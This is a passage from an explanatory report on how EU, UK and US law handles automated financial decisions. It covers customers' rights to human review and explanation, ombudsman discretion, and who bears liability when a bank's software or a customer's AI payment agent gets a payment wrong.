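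$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.38$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Managers often overestimate how consistent their staff are. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurer whose executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55%.

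High agreement doesn't prove that decisions are fair, since two officers can share a prejudice and copies of the same rule engine will always agree. Low agreement is more informative, because if the result depends mainly on which officer opens the file, the bank can hardly claim that escalation gives customers better judgment. But if Ruth Chang is right that some options are on a par, two careful officers may reasonably choose differently. So the bank should also compare their reasons and check whether both noticed the wages and the Friday deadline.

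The bank could also ask the parties whether they accept the decision. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, 2025) ran a field experiment at a large European savings bank that compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice from an AI and a human adviser together. Customers were more likely to follow the joint advice, especially on riskier investments, but apparently not because they thought it was better. Having a person involved made the advice more appealing.

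A bank could therefore improve its customer satisfaction scores by adding a friendly employee who doesn't change any decisions. To reduce this effect, the bank could show both the customer and the firm a written decision with reasons, without revealing whether a person or software made it, and ask each whether they could accept the result. The firm's answer matters as much as the customer's, because it is easy to please one of them at the other's expense.

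## When can a customer insist on a human decision?

A customer who is missing £50,000 may want to argue her case to a person, whether or not that person decides better than software. In the EU and the UK she can often insist on a human decision, but in the US she usually can't. Even where she can, the law seldom says whether the reviewer must be free to depart from the bank's rules. A reviewer who can only confirm that the software applied those rules correctly is little help to her in a novel conflict.

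Contestability is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. A customer has little of it if she never learns that software decided her case, can't find out the reason for the decision, or gets an answer only after the money has gone.

| Source of the right | Does a person have to look at the case? | Must that person be free to depart from the firm's rules? |
|---|---|---|
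| EU data protection law | Yes, if the customer asks and software alone made a significant decision | Unclear |
| EU consumer credit law | Yes, if the customer asks and the credit assessment used automated processing | Partly |
| UK data protection law | Yes, if the customer asks and software alone made a significant decision | Unclear |
| US credit and payment rules | No general requirement | No |
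| UK Financial Ombudsman Service | Yes | Yes, and the ombudsman can also depart from the law |

### Article 22

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

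There are three exceptions. A firm may let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. The firm must then let the customer obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If national law authorises the decision, that law must contain safeguards, which according to the CJEU include the same three rights. A bank that can rely on an exception may therefore automate the decision and involve a person only afterwards, if the customer asks.

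Only individuals have this right. If the firm that received the £50,000 is a company, it can't use Article 22 to demand that a person reconsider a freeze on its account. The customer on the other side of the dispute could still demand that a person review a refused refund.

Article 22 also doesn't specify what the reviewer may do. EU data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision. An employee could have that authority and still use it only to correct mistakes, such as a wrong date or a debt that belongs to someone else. In the £50,000 case, that employee would check whether the software had applied the code "authorised" correctly, but the customer's complaint is that neither code fits. She could argue that a right to contest a decision is meaningless if the reviewer can't consider her main objection. The bank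 could reply that the GDPR regulates how it uses her data and doesn't determine who should bear a loss.

### When a score is the decision

Many firms buy a score from another company and then make the final decision themselves, so it matters which step counts as the decision. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) concerns OQ, a woman who was refused a loan in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders made the decisions.

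The CJEU held that calculating the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, customers could be left without an explanation of their score, because the agency wouldn't have to explain the lender's decision and the lender generally couldn't explain how the agency had calculated the score.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rests on a factual finding by the German court that referred the case: a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The same score might not count as a decision at a bank whose staff regularly lent to people with low scores. A bank therefore needs to know how often its employees depart from the score, not just who signs the letter. The ruling doesn't specify how often they must do so for the score not to count as a decision.

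If the agency made the decision, the customer's right to human intervention applies to the agency, whose employee can correct a score but can't grant a loan. She still needs someone at the bank willing to lend despite the original score, but Article 22 doesn't give her a right to that person's help if the bank's own step isn't solely automated.

### A right to an explanation

A customer can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of a credit agency's automated assessment. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent also suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal even harder to understand.

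The CJEU held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow them. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A lender might, for example, tell an applicant that it would have approved her if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months.

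If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a rule.

In the £50,000 case, such an explanation would show the customer that her refund depended on the choice between two codes, but it would give her no right to a third option.

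An explanation may also come too late. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency owed the woman a better explanation, or at least better reasons for withholding one. The CJEU clarified what that duty meant more than five years later, and the case then had to return to Vienna. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long. In ordinary cases, the GDPR generally gives a firm a month to respond to a request, which is too long for a customer due to buy a house on Friday.

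### Credit assessments

The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), gives loan applicants a more specific right to a human assessment. It applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee approve the software's answer. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her must tell her about the automated processing, this right, and how to contest the result.

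The reviewer has some freedom. If an applicant delivers food through an app and the lender's model can't reliably assess her irregular income, an employee could read her bank statements, conclude that she can afford the loan and approve it, even if the lender's policy would normally reject her score. But the directive allows credit only where the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A reviewer who still thinks she probably can't repay has to refuse, even if people like her have been treated unfairly in the past.

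A lender also can't later cancel a loan or worsen its terms because it assessed the borrower badly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. This protects borrowers, but it may make reviewers reluctant to overrule a refusal.

Far more loans now qualify. The Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) explains that the directive removes the old €200 minimum, raises the upper limit from €75,000 to €100,000 and covers some interest-free instalment plans. Someone refused an instalment plan for a coat might therefore be able to ask for a human decision. Existing contracts mostly stay under the old rules, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026).

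Member states had to pass their own laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, and many were late. On 1 October 2026 the European Commission gave 16 of the 27 states two months to respond because they had not reported putting the rules fully into national law, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal para transpor diretiva sobre contratos* (2026). They were Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Spain.

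A state on that list may still have had some of the rules in place. Ireland has since made regulations that apply from 20 November. Malta's regulator had set the same date for its revised bank rules, according to Mondaq's *Malta's Transposition Of The Consumer Credit Directive II*. Among the states not on the list, Greece's new law took effect on time, as Bernitsas' *Greece’s New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026) confirms, and so did Austria's. Heute's *EU ändert Kreditvergabe in Österreich ab sofort völlig* (2026) reports that Austrian consumers now have an express right to have a person check an algorithm's credit decision. The directive harmonises the law fully, so states may not in principle deviate from it even in consumers' favour, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The New Consumer Credit Law Amendment Act 2026 (VerKRÄG 2026)* (2026). Austria therefore could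 not simply have given consumers a stronger right.

*Nova Diretiva do Crédito ao Consumo* (2026), an opinion piece in ECO, noted that nobody had yet seen a draft of Portugal's law implementing the directive. Without such a law, a borrower can't invoke the directive directly against a private lender, although a court should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. She can still use Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies without any national law.

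In another CJEU case, a bank had refused someone a basic payment account solely because his or her name was on a US sanctions list. In June 2026 the court held that banks may not reject applicants automatically on that ground, according to NOVA Consumer Lab's *Review of the case law of the European Court of Justice* (2026). An employee who applied the same policy by hand would presumably break the law too, so a right to a human decision would help such an applicant less than a limit on the policy itself.

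### The UK after the 2025 Act

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 that took effect in February 2026. For most personal data, a firm may now let software make significant decisions even if none of the three exceptions applies. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

The firm must still tell the customer about such a decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, so they could widen or narrow the right without a new Act. Approving hundreds of cases an hour without reading them should not count, but reading each file and following a strict policy might. A customer whose file was read in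 this way could then get the same rigid answer that an automated system would have given, with no right to a further review.

If software refuses to refund the £50,000, the customer can probably insist that a person review the case, because the refusal affects her so seriously. The Act doesn't give that person any particular freedom to decide the outcome. UK payment rules generally require a bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If the payment is coded "unauthorised", she could therefore have the money before Friday, whereas a careful human review might take longer.

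### The US

A US lender that refuses credit generally has to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards. If the refusal relied on a credit report, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors in it.

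An applicant who learns that the lender refused her because of a debt she never owed can have the record corrected and apply again. If the record is right but the policy doesn't fit her circumstances well, the notice gives her only an explanation. The lender doesn't have to have a person reconsider the decision.

For payments, Regulation E requires a bank to investigate errors that consumers report. The bank normally has 10 business days, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. If it finds no error, it must explain why in writing and, on request, provide the documents it relied on. The regulation doesn't require that a person do the investigating, but an automated investigation can fail to meet its requirements. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined Bank of America $100 million over its handling of unemployment benefits during the pandemic. The bank had used an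 automated fraud filter in place of reasonable investigations and frozen the accounts of people who had done nothing wrong.

Regulation E would also be hard to apply to the £50,000 payment. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by "a person other than the consumer" without actual authority, and generally excludes transfers by someone the consumer gave her card or login to. The drafters had relatives and employees in mind. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it is unclear how the definition or the exclusion applies to it. An investigator who finds no error under the regulation has no duty to ask whether the result is fair.

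From 1 January 2027, California's privacy rules will let people opt out of some significant automated decisions, including decisions about loans, unless the business offers an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the result. But the state's privacy law exempts data covered by the federal financial privacy statute, including much of what a bank knows about its customers.

### An ombudsman who can depart from the rules

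The UK created the Financial Ombudsman Service in 2000, and its staff have the freedom that most of these reviewers lack. The service decides complaints by consumers and small businesses against financial firms, and complaining is free. An investigator first suggests an outcome, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. If the customer accepts that decision, it binds the firm, up to a limit of more than £400,000.

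By statute, the ombudsman decides what is "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". The ombudsman must consider the law, regulators' rules and guidance, industry codes and good practice, but doesn't have to follow them. In a 2008 case brought by the financial adviser Heather Moor & Edgecomb, the Court of Appeal confirmed that an ombudsman may reach a different result from a court if the ombudsman explains why in the decision.

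This suits a dispute with no precedent. An ombudsman could accept that the bank broke no rule and still tell it to pay part of the £50,000, for example because it ignored an obvious warning sign, a payment ten times larger than the customer's usual transfers. But the ombudsman can't order the firm that received the money to repay it, because that firm isn't a financial business. The ombudsman can mainly decide how much the bank should pay from its own funds, which is only one of the options the bank had at the start.

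The ombudsman can't help by Friday either. A UK bank normally has 15 business days to answer a complaint about a payment, and 35 in exceptional cases, before the customer can go to the ombudsman. The ombudsman may then take months to decide, and could award her compensation for losing the house but couldn't get it back.

### Is case-by-case fairness too unpredictable?

Heather Moor & Edgecomb argued that a firm can't plan its business if an ombudsman may depart from the law. The judges replied that the ombudsman must consider the law and give reasons, which they thought made the system predictable enough. Some firms weren't convinced. In January 2024 an ombudsman upheld a complaint about commission that a Barclays lending business had paid to a car dealer in 2018, although the FCA didn't ban that type of commission until 2021. The High Court rejected Barclays' challenge that December. The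 ombudsman had relied partly on law and rules that already applied in 2018, so the decision didn't simply impose a new standard afterwards. But lenders had made a very large number of similar loans and faced claims on them too.

In Kaplow's terms, "fair and reasonable" is a standard, so a firm learns exactly what it requires only after acting. That uncertainty is a serious drawback where a clear rule already exists and thousands of customers have relied on it. It matters less in a novel conflict, where the bank had no clear rule to rely on.

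A greater worry in a novel conflict is that two ombudsmen might decide the same case differently. The Financial Ombudsman Service publishes its final decisions, and the FCA expects firms to learn from them, but one ombudsman's decision doesn't bind other ombudsmen. The service could give two ombudsmen the same files and publish how often they agree. A bank could also give the same files to two of its own reviewers.

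In July 2025 the Treasury proposed to narrow the test. The ombudsman would have to find that a firm that had complied with the relevant FCA rules, as the FCA intended them, had acted fairly. It would refer unclear questions about those rules to the FCA, and most complaints about events more than 10 years old would be too late. The change to the test needs an Act of Parliament, and the ombudsman keeps its existing discretion until that Act takes effect.

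The proposal would probably make decisions on routine complaints easier to predict. It would help less with a novel conflict, since no specific FCA rule would cover what happened. The FCA does have very broad rules, including firms' duty to avoid causing customers foreseeable harm. If it were unclear whether a firm had met that duty, the FCA would have to decide what the duty required in a situation nobody had considered, so the discretion would move from the ombudsman to the FCA.

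### The insurance test case

The ombudsman settles one complaint at a time, which works badly when thousands of people have the same new problem. In March 2020 the UK government ordered many businesses to close because of Covid-19. Some had insurance that covered interruption caused by a notifiable disease within, say, 25 miles of the premises. Insurers refused many claims, arguing that the closures were a response to the whole pandemic, so a pub would have had to close even without any cases nearby.

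Both sides had reasonable arguments. The pub had paid for cover against disease and there were cases nearby, while the insurers had never priced the policies for a national shutdown. In June 2020 the FCA took eight insurers to court on behalf of policyholders. It was the first case under a procedure for questions of general importance to financial markets, which doesn't require an individual customer to sue. The two sides agreed on many of the facts and chose 21 sample policy wordings. The FCA estimated that the outcome could affect about 370,000 policyholders.

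The Supreme Court mostly sided with the FCA in January 2021, about seven months after the case began. It imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single person was needed, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody had caused the fall. In the same way, every case of Covid-19, including those within 25 miles of the pub, was a cause of the closures. The court also overruled a 2010 decision on hurricane damage to a New Orleans hotel that insurers had relied on. One of the Supreme Court judges had been the judge in that case and another had been an arbitrator, and both concluded that they had been wrong.

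Seven months is fast for litigation that reaches the Supreme Court, but a café without savings might not have lasted that long. The answer was also incomplete, and in 2024 the Court of Appeal was still deciding how the Supreme Court's reasoning applied to policies that covered disease only at the business's own premises.

Unlike the ombudsman, the court had to work from the contracts, so it could not split the losses just because both sides had a point. But its ruling on what the policies meant bound the eight insurers and guided everyone else whose policies had similar wording.

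A test case would be excessive for a single £50,000 payment. It would make more sense in the earlier example of 20,000 customers whose AI agent overpaid by £90 each, since none of them would sue alone. Their banks could ask a court whether such payments are authorised, and each customer could then cite the ruling when asking a person to review her case.

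## Who answers in law when the decision goes wrong?

The law is clearest about a bank's own software, because the bank is responsible for whatever it does. It is less clear when a manager, an employee or a supplier is also responsible, and least clear about a payment that the customer's own software started. Until a court rules on payments by AI agents, the customer who lost £50,000, her bank and the company that supplied her agent can each argue that someone else should bear the loss.

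### The firm

A firm can't avoid liability by blaming its software, which isn't a legal person and has no money to pay anyone. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled against Air Canada after the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that, in effect, the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA takes a similar view of financial firms, which can't outsource responsibility to algorithms, technology vendors or language models.

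A customer of a UK bank can sue the bank for breaking their contract or the payment regulations, or complain to the ombudsman. The FCA can also fine the bank, for example under the Consumer Duty, which since 2023 has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Customers can't sue for a breach of that duty.

The bank usually argues that it followed the rules and took reasonable care. Care is no defence where the obligation is strict, as with refunds of unauthorised payments, so the parties argue over whether the obligation applies. Where the bank only had to act reasonably, a novel conflict can help its case, because nobody else had an answer either. But novelty is a much weaker excuse for being unprepared. The courts upheld the LME's decision to cancel trades in an emergency, but the FCA still fined the exchange for failing to train its overnight staff.

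### US guidance on models

US bank supervisors have recently relaxed what they expect banks to do about their models. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced most of the guidance that banks had used since 2011. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), describes how banks should develop, test and monitor models. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent and influential enough to get a model changed. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

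SR 26-2 covers only one of the three kinds of software that might handle the £50,000 payment:

| Software | Covered by SR 26-2? |
|---|---|
| A statistical model that scores the payment for fraud | Yes |
| A rule engine that codes the payment "authorised" | No, unless statistical, economic or financial theory underlies its rules |
| A language model or AI agent that handles the complaint | No |

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance isn't binding even for the models it covers. A bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

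Sullivan & Cromwell, a US law firm, notes that the excluded tools remain subject to the agencies' general expectations about risk management. As of 9 July, the agencies were still only planning to ask banks how they use AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old guidance was a poor fit for language models but objects that the agencies put nothing in its place. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who is accountable for each one, which leaves the bank to guess what a good answer would be.

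Extending SR 26-2 to agents would only partly help with novel conflicts. One of its main tests compares a model's outputs with later outcomes, but no later outcome will show who should have borne the £50,000 loss. Effective challenge would be more useful, because an expert could ask in advance what the software does when neither code fits.

### The named senior manager

UK banks have to name their senior managers and record what each one is responsible for. If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that part of the business, but only if they prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A customer can't use these rules to make the manager compensate her for a £50,000 loss.

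Regulators have declined to create a dedicated role for AI. Attention will often fall on the chief operating officer, who usually oversees technology, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks other managers will also be accountable for AI in their own areas. For example, the head of complaints probably couldn't escape responsibility for an AI agent that handles complaints by blaming the technology department.

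A manager can't take a supplier's word that a system works. In April 2018 the UK bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't get into their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not obtained sufficient assurance that the supplier was ready.

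Addleshaw Goddard describes a harder case, in which a manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot, despite advice that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly for reasons nobody can yet fix. The average decision time falls from a month to two days. For 95% of customers the outcome is the same but faster, while the other 5% suffer serious harm, which would be 5,000 people at a bank with 100,000 customers.

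The firm sees strong arguments that this manager isn't "personally culpable", the test in the FCA's guidance on its conduct rules, but concedes that the point is arguable. Much would depend on who the 5% were. If the failures were scattered at random, the manager could do little except monitor the tool and react quickly. If they were mostly in unfamiliar disputes that the manager could have sent to a person, the good results for everyone else would be a weaker defence.

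Novelty therefore gives a manager only limited protection. Nobody could have expected the manager to foresee this particular £50,000 payment. But a bank can estimate from its own records that it will receive, say, 3,000 disputes of unfamiliar types next year, so the manager can hardly claim to be surprised when one arrives.

### What counts as a reasonable step?

In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee accused regulators of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed the public to serious harm. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how much assurance senior managers need about their AI systems. The committee had heard that some managers struggled to assess the risks of opaque tools. Addleshaw Goddard notes that worries about personal liability may also have discouraged some firms from using AI.

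The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the accusation, Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*. The FCA argued that the speed of change was a reason to avoid "traditional methods of rules and guidance", according to Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*. The FCA agreed to publish examples of good practice instead.

Meanwhile, the FCA's board had asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to review how AI might change retail finance. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) sets out seven recommendations, one of which is to monitor the move to autonomous systems and adapt the regulatory framework. The review concluded that the existing framework was sound. It also described five degrees of autonomy, listed in Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled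 Retail Financial Services* (2026):

| The person's role | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Operator | Helps when asked |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person |
| Consultant | Leads, with guidance from the person |
| Approver | Prepares the work, and the person signs off key steps |
| Observer | Carries out approved actions while the person monitors |

Aveni's *Mills Review findings*, a blog post by a company that sells AI to financial firms, reports that the review found the Senior Managers regime works well for the first three roles. It works less well for approvers and observers, because it becomes difficult to show that anyone is really in control. CMS's *The Mills Review* explains that the review left open how the duty to take reasonable steps applies to these two roles and recommended that the FCA clarify it.

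The FCA's examples, published on 19 October 2026, include 20 short case studies but no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* lists some of the good practice, such as managers seeking expertise when they need it and human oversight that is more than a formality. Some firms had deployed AI before setting up proper governance, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision.

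BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the examples shed little light on what the FCA expects. The complaint seems fair for novel conflicts. A manager can learn from the examples that the bank needs a route for escalation, but not how many unfamiliar cases the software may decide or how good the reviewers must be. A detailed checklist would be clearer, but it would also have gaps, and a manager who had completed it might feel less need to look for them.

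### The employee who approved the decision

Most UK bank staff must follow conduct rules that require due skill, care and diligence, and the FCA can fine an employee who breaks them. As with managers, the FCA considers whether the employee acted deliberately or fell below the standard that was reasonable in the circumstances. A customer would normally claim against the bank, which is legally responsible for mistakes its employees make in their work.

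An employee who had only two codes to choose from, half an hour to decide and no power to offer anything else has a strong defence. So does one who couldn't see what the software had done. In TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an executive at the automation company UiPath warns that a reviewer may not know which systems an agent has used or what actions it has already taken. The problem is real, although UiPath sells software for tracking this.

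A novel case usually strengthens the employee's defence, because there was no known answer to miss. The exception is an employee who noticed that neither code fitted, knew the bank's procedure for escalating such cases, and approved the output anyway.

The EU's AI Act addresses the reviewer's position by placing duties on companies. For systems it classes as high-risk, the supplier must design the software so that a person can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The firm using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A bank that assigns oversight to someone with no power to override the software is at fault.

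These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them. For the category that includes lending, they now apply from 2 December 2027. They cover only some financial decisions. The high-risk list includes software that assesses an individual's creditworthiness, but it specifically excludes fraud detection and doesn't mention payment disputes or margin calls. So the duties will cover a refused loan but probably not a freeze on the firm's remaining £20,000.

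Ruta Merkeviciute of the European Banking Authority, which writes rules for banks in the EU, says in Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* that people should check the results of AI credit assessments at many points in the process, not only at the end. With many checks, several employees might each approve part of a decision, which would make it harder to hold any one of them responsible for the result.

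### The software supplier

A bank that has compensated its customers may try to recover the money from its software supplier, but its contract with the supplier usually limits how much it can recover. According to the American Banker piece, the usual cap is 12 months of fees, though the piece cites no survey and contracts vary.

Suppose a bank pays £300,000 a year for software that wrongly refuses 4,000 refunds averaging £250 each. The bank owes its customers £1 million. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees, the bank can recover at most £300,000 and must bear the other £700,000. An English court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a supplier's standard terms, but it is less likely to do so for a large bank that had lawyers and could have negotiated. Insurance may not cover the loss either. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard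 wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

The supplier can also argue that the software worked as promised. This argument is stronger in a novel case, because a supplier that agreed to sort disputes into 23 categories never agreed to deal with one that fits none of them. The bank would be in a better position if the contract required the software to report when no category applied.

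The bank also cannot easily excuse a bad decision to its regulator by saying it could not see how the software worked. Under SR 26-2, sound practice includes validating a supplier's model even if the supplier won't share its code. The FCA's examples of good and poor practice also apply to third-party tools, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

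Customers normally have no contract with their bank's supplier, and English law rarely lets people sue for negligence over purely financial losses. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require the victim to prove fault. But they cover only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who has only lost money can't claim under them.

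The customer in the £50,000 case has a stronger claim against the company that sold her the AI agent, because she has a contract with that company. Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a company that sells digital content to a consumer can't exclude or limit its liability for content that is of unsatisfactory quality or not as described. So if she pays £10 a month for the agent, a clause capping her claim at a year's fees, £120, might not bind her. The company could argue that it supplied a service rather than digital content, and the protection for services is different and mostly weaker. If the agent was free, her claim would be weaker still.

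### Was the payment authorised?

The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require UK banks to refund unauthorised payments quickly. A bank can refuse if the customer acted fraudulently or, through gross negligence, failed to protect her login details. If she authorised the payment, the bank usually owes her nothing for carrying it out correctly. This division makes sense for the cases it was meant for, because a bank is better able than its customers to stop thieves, and customers are responsible for their own spending.

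A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the way that she and the bank had agreed. The agent used the agreed channel, but she had consented only to a payment of £5,000 into her savings. The bank can argue that it could not have known what she had privately told the agent. However, the bank has the burden of proof, and a record that her login was used isn't necessarily enough.

If a human bookkeeper had made the same mistake, a court could ask what authority the customer had given him and what authority she had led the bank to believe he had. Software can't legally be an agent. A court might treat the software as a tool and the extra zero as the customer's own mistake, as if she had typed it. Or the court might apply the rules for human agents to the software.

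A bank's liability could depend on whether a court treats the customer's software as a tool or like a human agent. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's own clear instruction, even if a fraudster has tricked her into giving it. But if the bank has reasonable grounds to believe that a customer's human agent is trying to defraud her, it must check with her first. The customer therefore has a better argument if the software is treated like a human agent, although she would have to persuade a court to extend the bank's duty from fraud to honest mistakes.

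Under the 2017 regulations, a customer who lets a business take a payment without fixing the exact amount, as with some hotel bills, can reclaim it if the sum was more than she could reasonably have expected. The £50,000 payment fits this description well, but the rule covers only payments started by or through the recipient. Parliament or the FCA could write a similar rule for AI agents, but they would still have to decide whether the bank or the agent's supplier should pay for the refund.

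The rules on reimbursing fraud victims don't help her either, because they require someone to have deceived the customer, and nobody deceived her. Dunham raises the case of a fraudster who manipulates the AI agent, rather than the customer, into sending the money. It is unclear whether the rules would apply then.

Liability may also depend on how the agent connects to the account. Some companies have a licence to start payments from their customers' bank accounts. If such a company starts an unauthorised payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company if it was at fault. If the agent logged in with the customer's password instead, the bank cannot recover the money this way, and may accuse her of breaking the terms of her account.

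### Proposals for AI agents

Dunham reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about the legal problems of AI that carries out transactions for consumers. Bailey is cautious about regulating advanced AI in general. In The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026), he argues for rigorous testing before and after deployment, and accepts that formal regulation may follow. Testing should reduce mistaken payments, but it can't determine who bears the losses from those that still occur.

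The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has asked for more work on AI agents in payments, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The FCA plans a framework for "agentic finance" covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*. Rules on delegated authority could settle whether a bank must check an agent's limits before paying. The Mills Review, as quoted by CIO Dive, also highlights the terms on which outside systems can "initiate actions" at a bank.

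Dunham would divide responsibility by fault, so that banks answer for their own failures and technology companies for products that are defective or don't work as promised. He also wants customers to be told exactly what authority they are giving an agent, including any financial limit. These proposals are sensible but incomplete, because an agent might make a mistake even though its supplier had taken every reasonable precaution and the bank had done nothing wrong. In that case, fault wouldn't determine who should pay.

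Payment companies have focused on recording what the customer agreed to. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard announced systems that give an AI agent its own payment credentials, with limits set by the customer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same year, uses digitally signed "mandates" that can record a spending limit and other conditions. If the customer had signed a mandate for "up to £5,000, to my savings account only" and the bank's software had checked it, the £50,000 payment would have failed.

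These systems mainly concern purchases from merchants, but she lost her money through a bank transfer. They also depend on precise instructions. If she had signed a mandate to "keep my savings topped up", the parties could still argue about whether she had authorised the payment.

### Who would answer for the £50,000?

For the UK customer, some of these points are settled and others are open to argument:

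| Question | Status | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Can the bank blame its own software or supplier? | Settled | No |
| If the payment was unauthorised, must the bank refund it quickly? | Settled | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Did the customer authorise it? | Argued | The bank must prove that she did |
| Was she grossly negligent in giving the agent access? | Argued | The bank must prove this too |
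| Must the agent's supplier compensate her? | Argued | It depends on the contract, any licence and what went wrong |
| Can she make a senior manager or employee repay her? | Mostly settled | No, her claim is normally against the bank |
| Could a regulator fine a senior manager? | Argued | Only if the bank broke a rule and the manager failed to take reasonable steps |

The burden of proof gives her an advantage in court, but the bank still decides first. It can refund her now and pursue the agent's supplier later. If it refuses and turns out to be wrong, it will owe her the same money after she has lost the house.

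## How should authority and responsibility be divided between people and systems?

The bank has to decide in advance who may act when neither of its codes fits, even though a court can decide later who should have borne the £50,000 loss. Most of the relevant theories support letting software decide cases that a rule already settles and giving the rest to a named person with the time, information and money to act on them. They disagree more about who deserves blame when that goes wrong.

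### Who decides what nobody foresaw?

Residual authority is the right to decide whatever a contract or rulebook does not cover, and none covers everything. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that owning something largely means holding this right. If a contract for renting a machine does not cover night shifts, the owner decides whether the machine runs at night.

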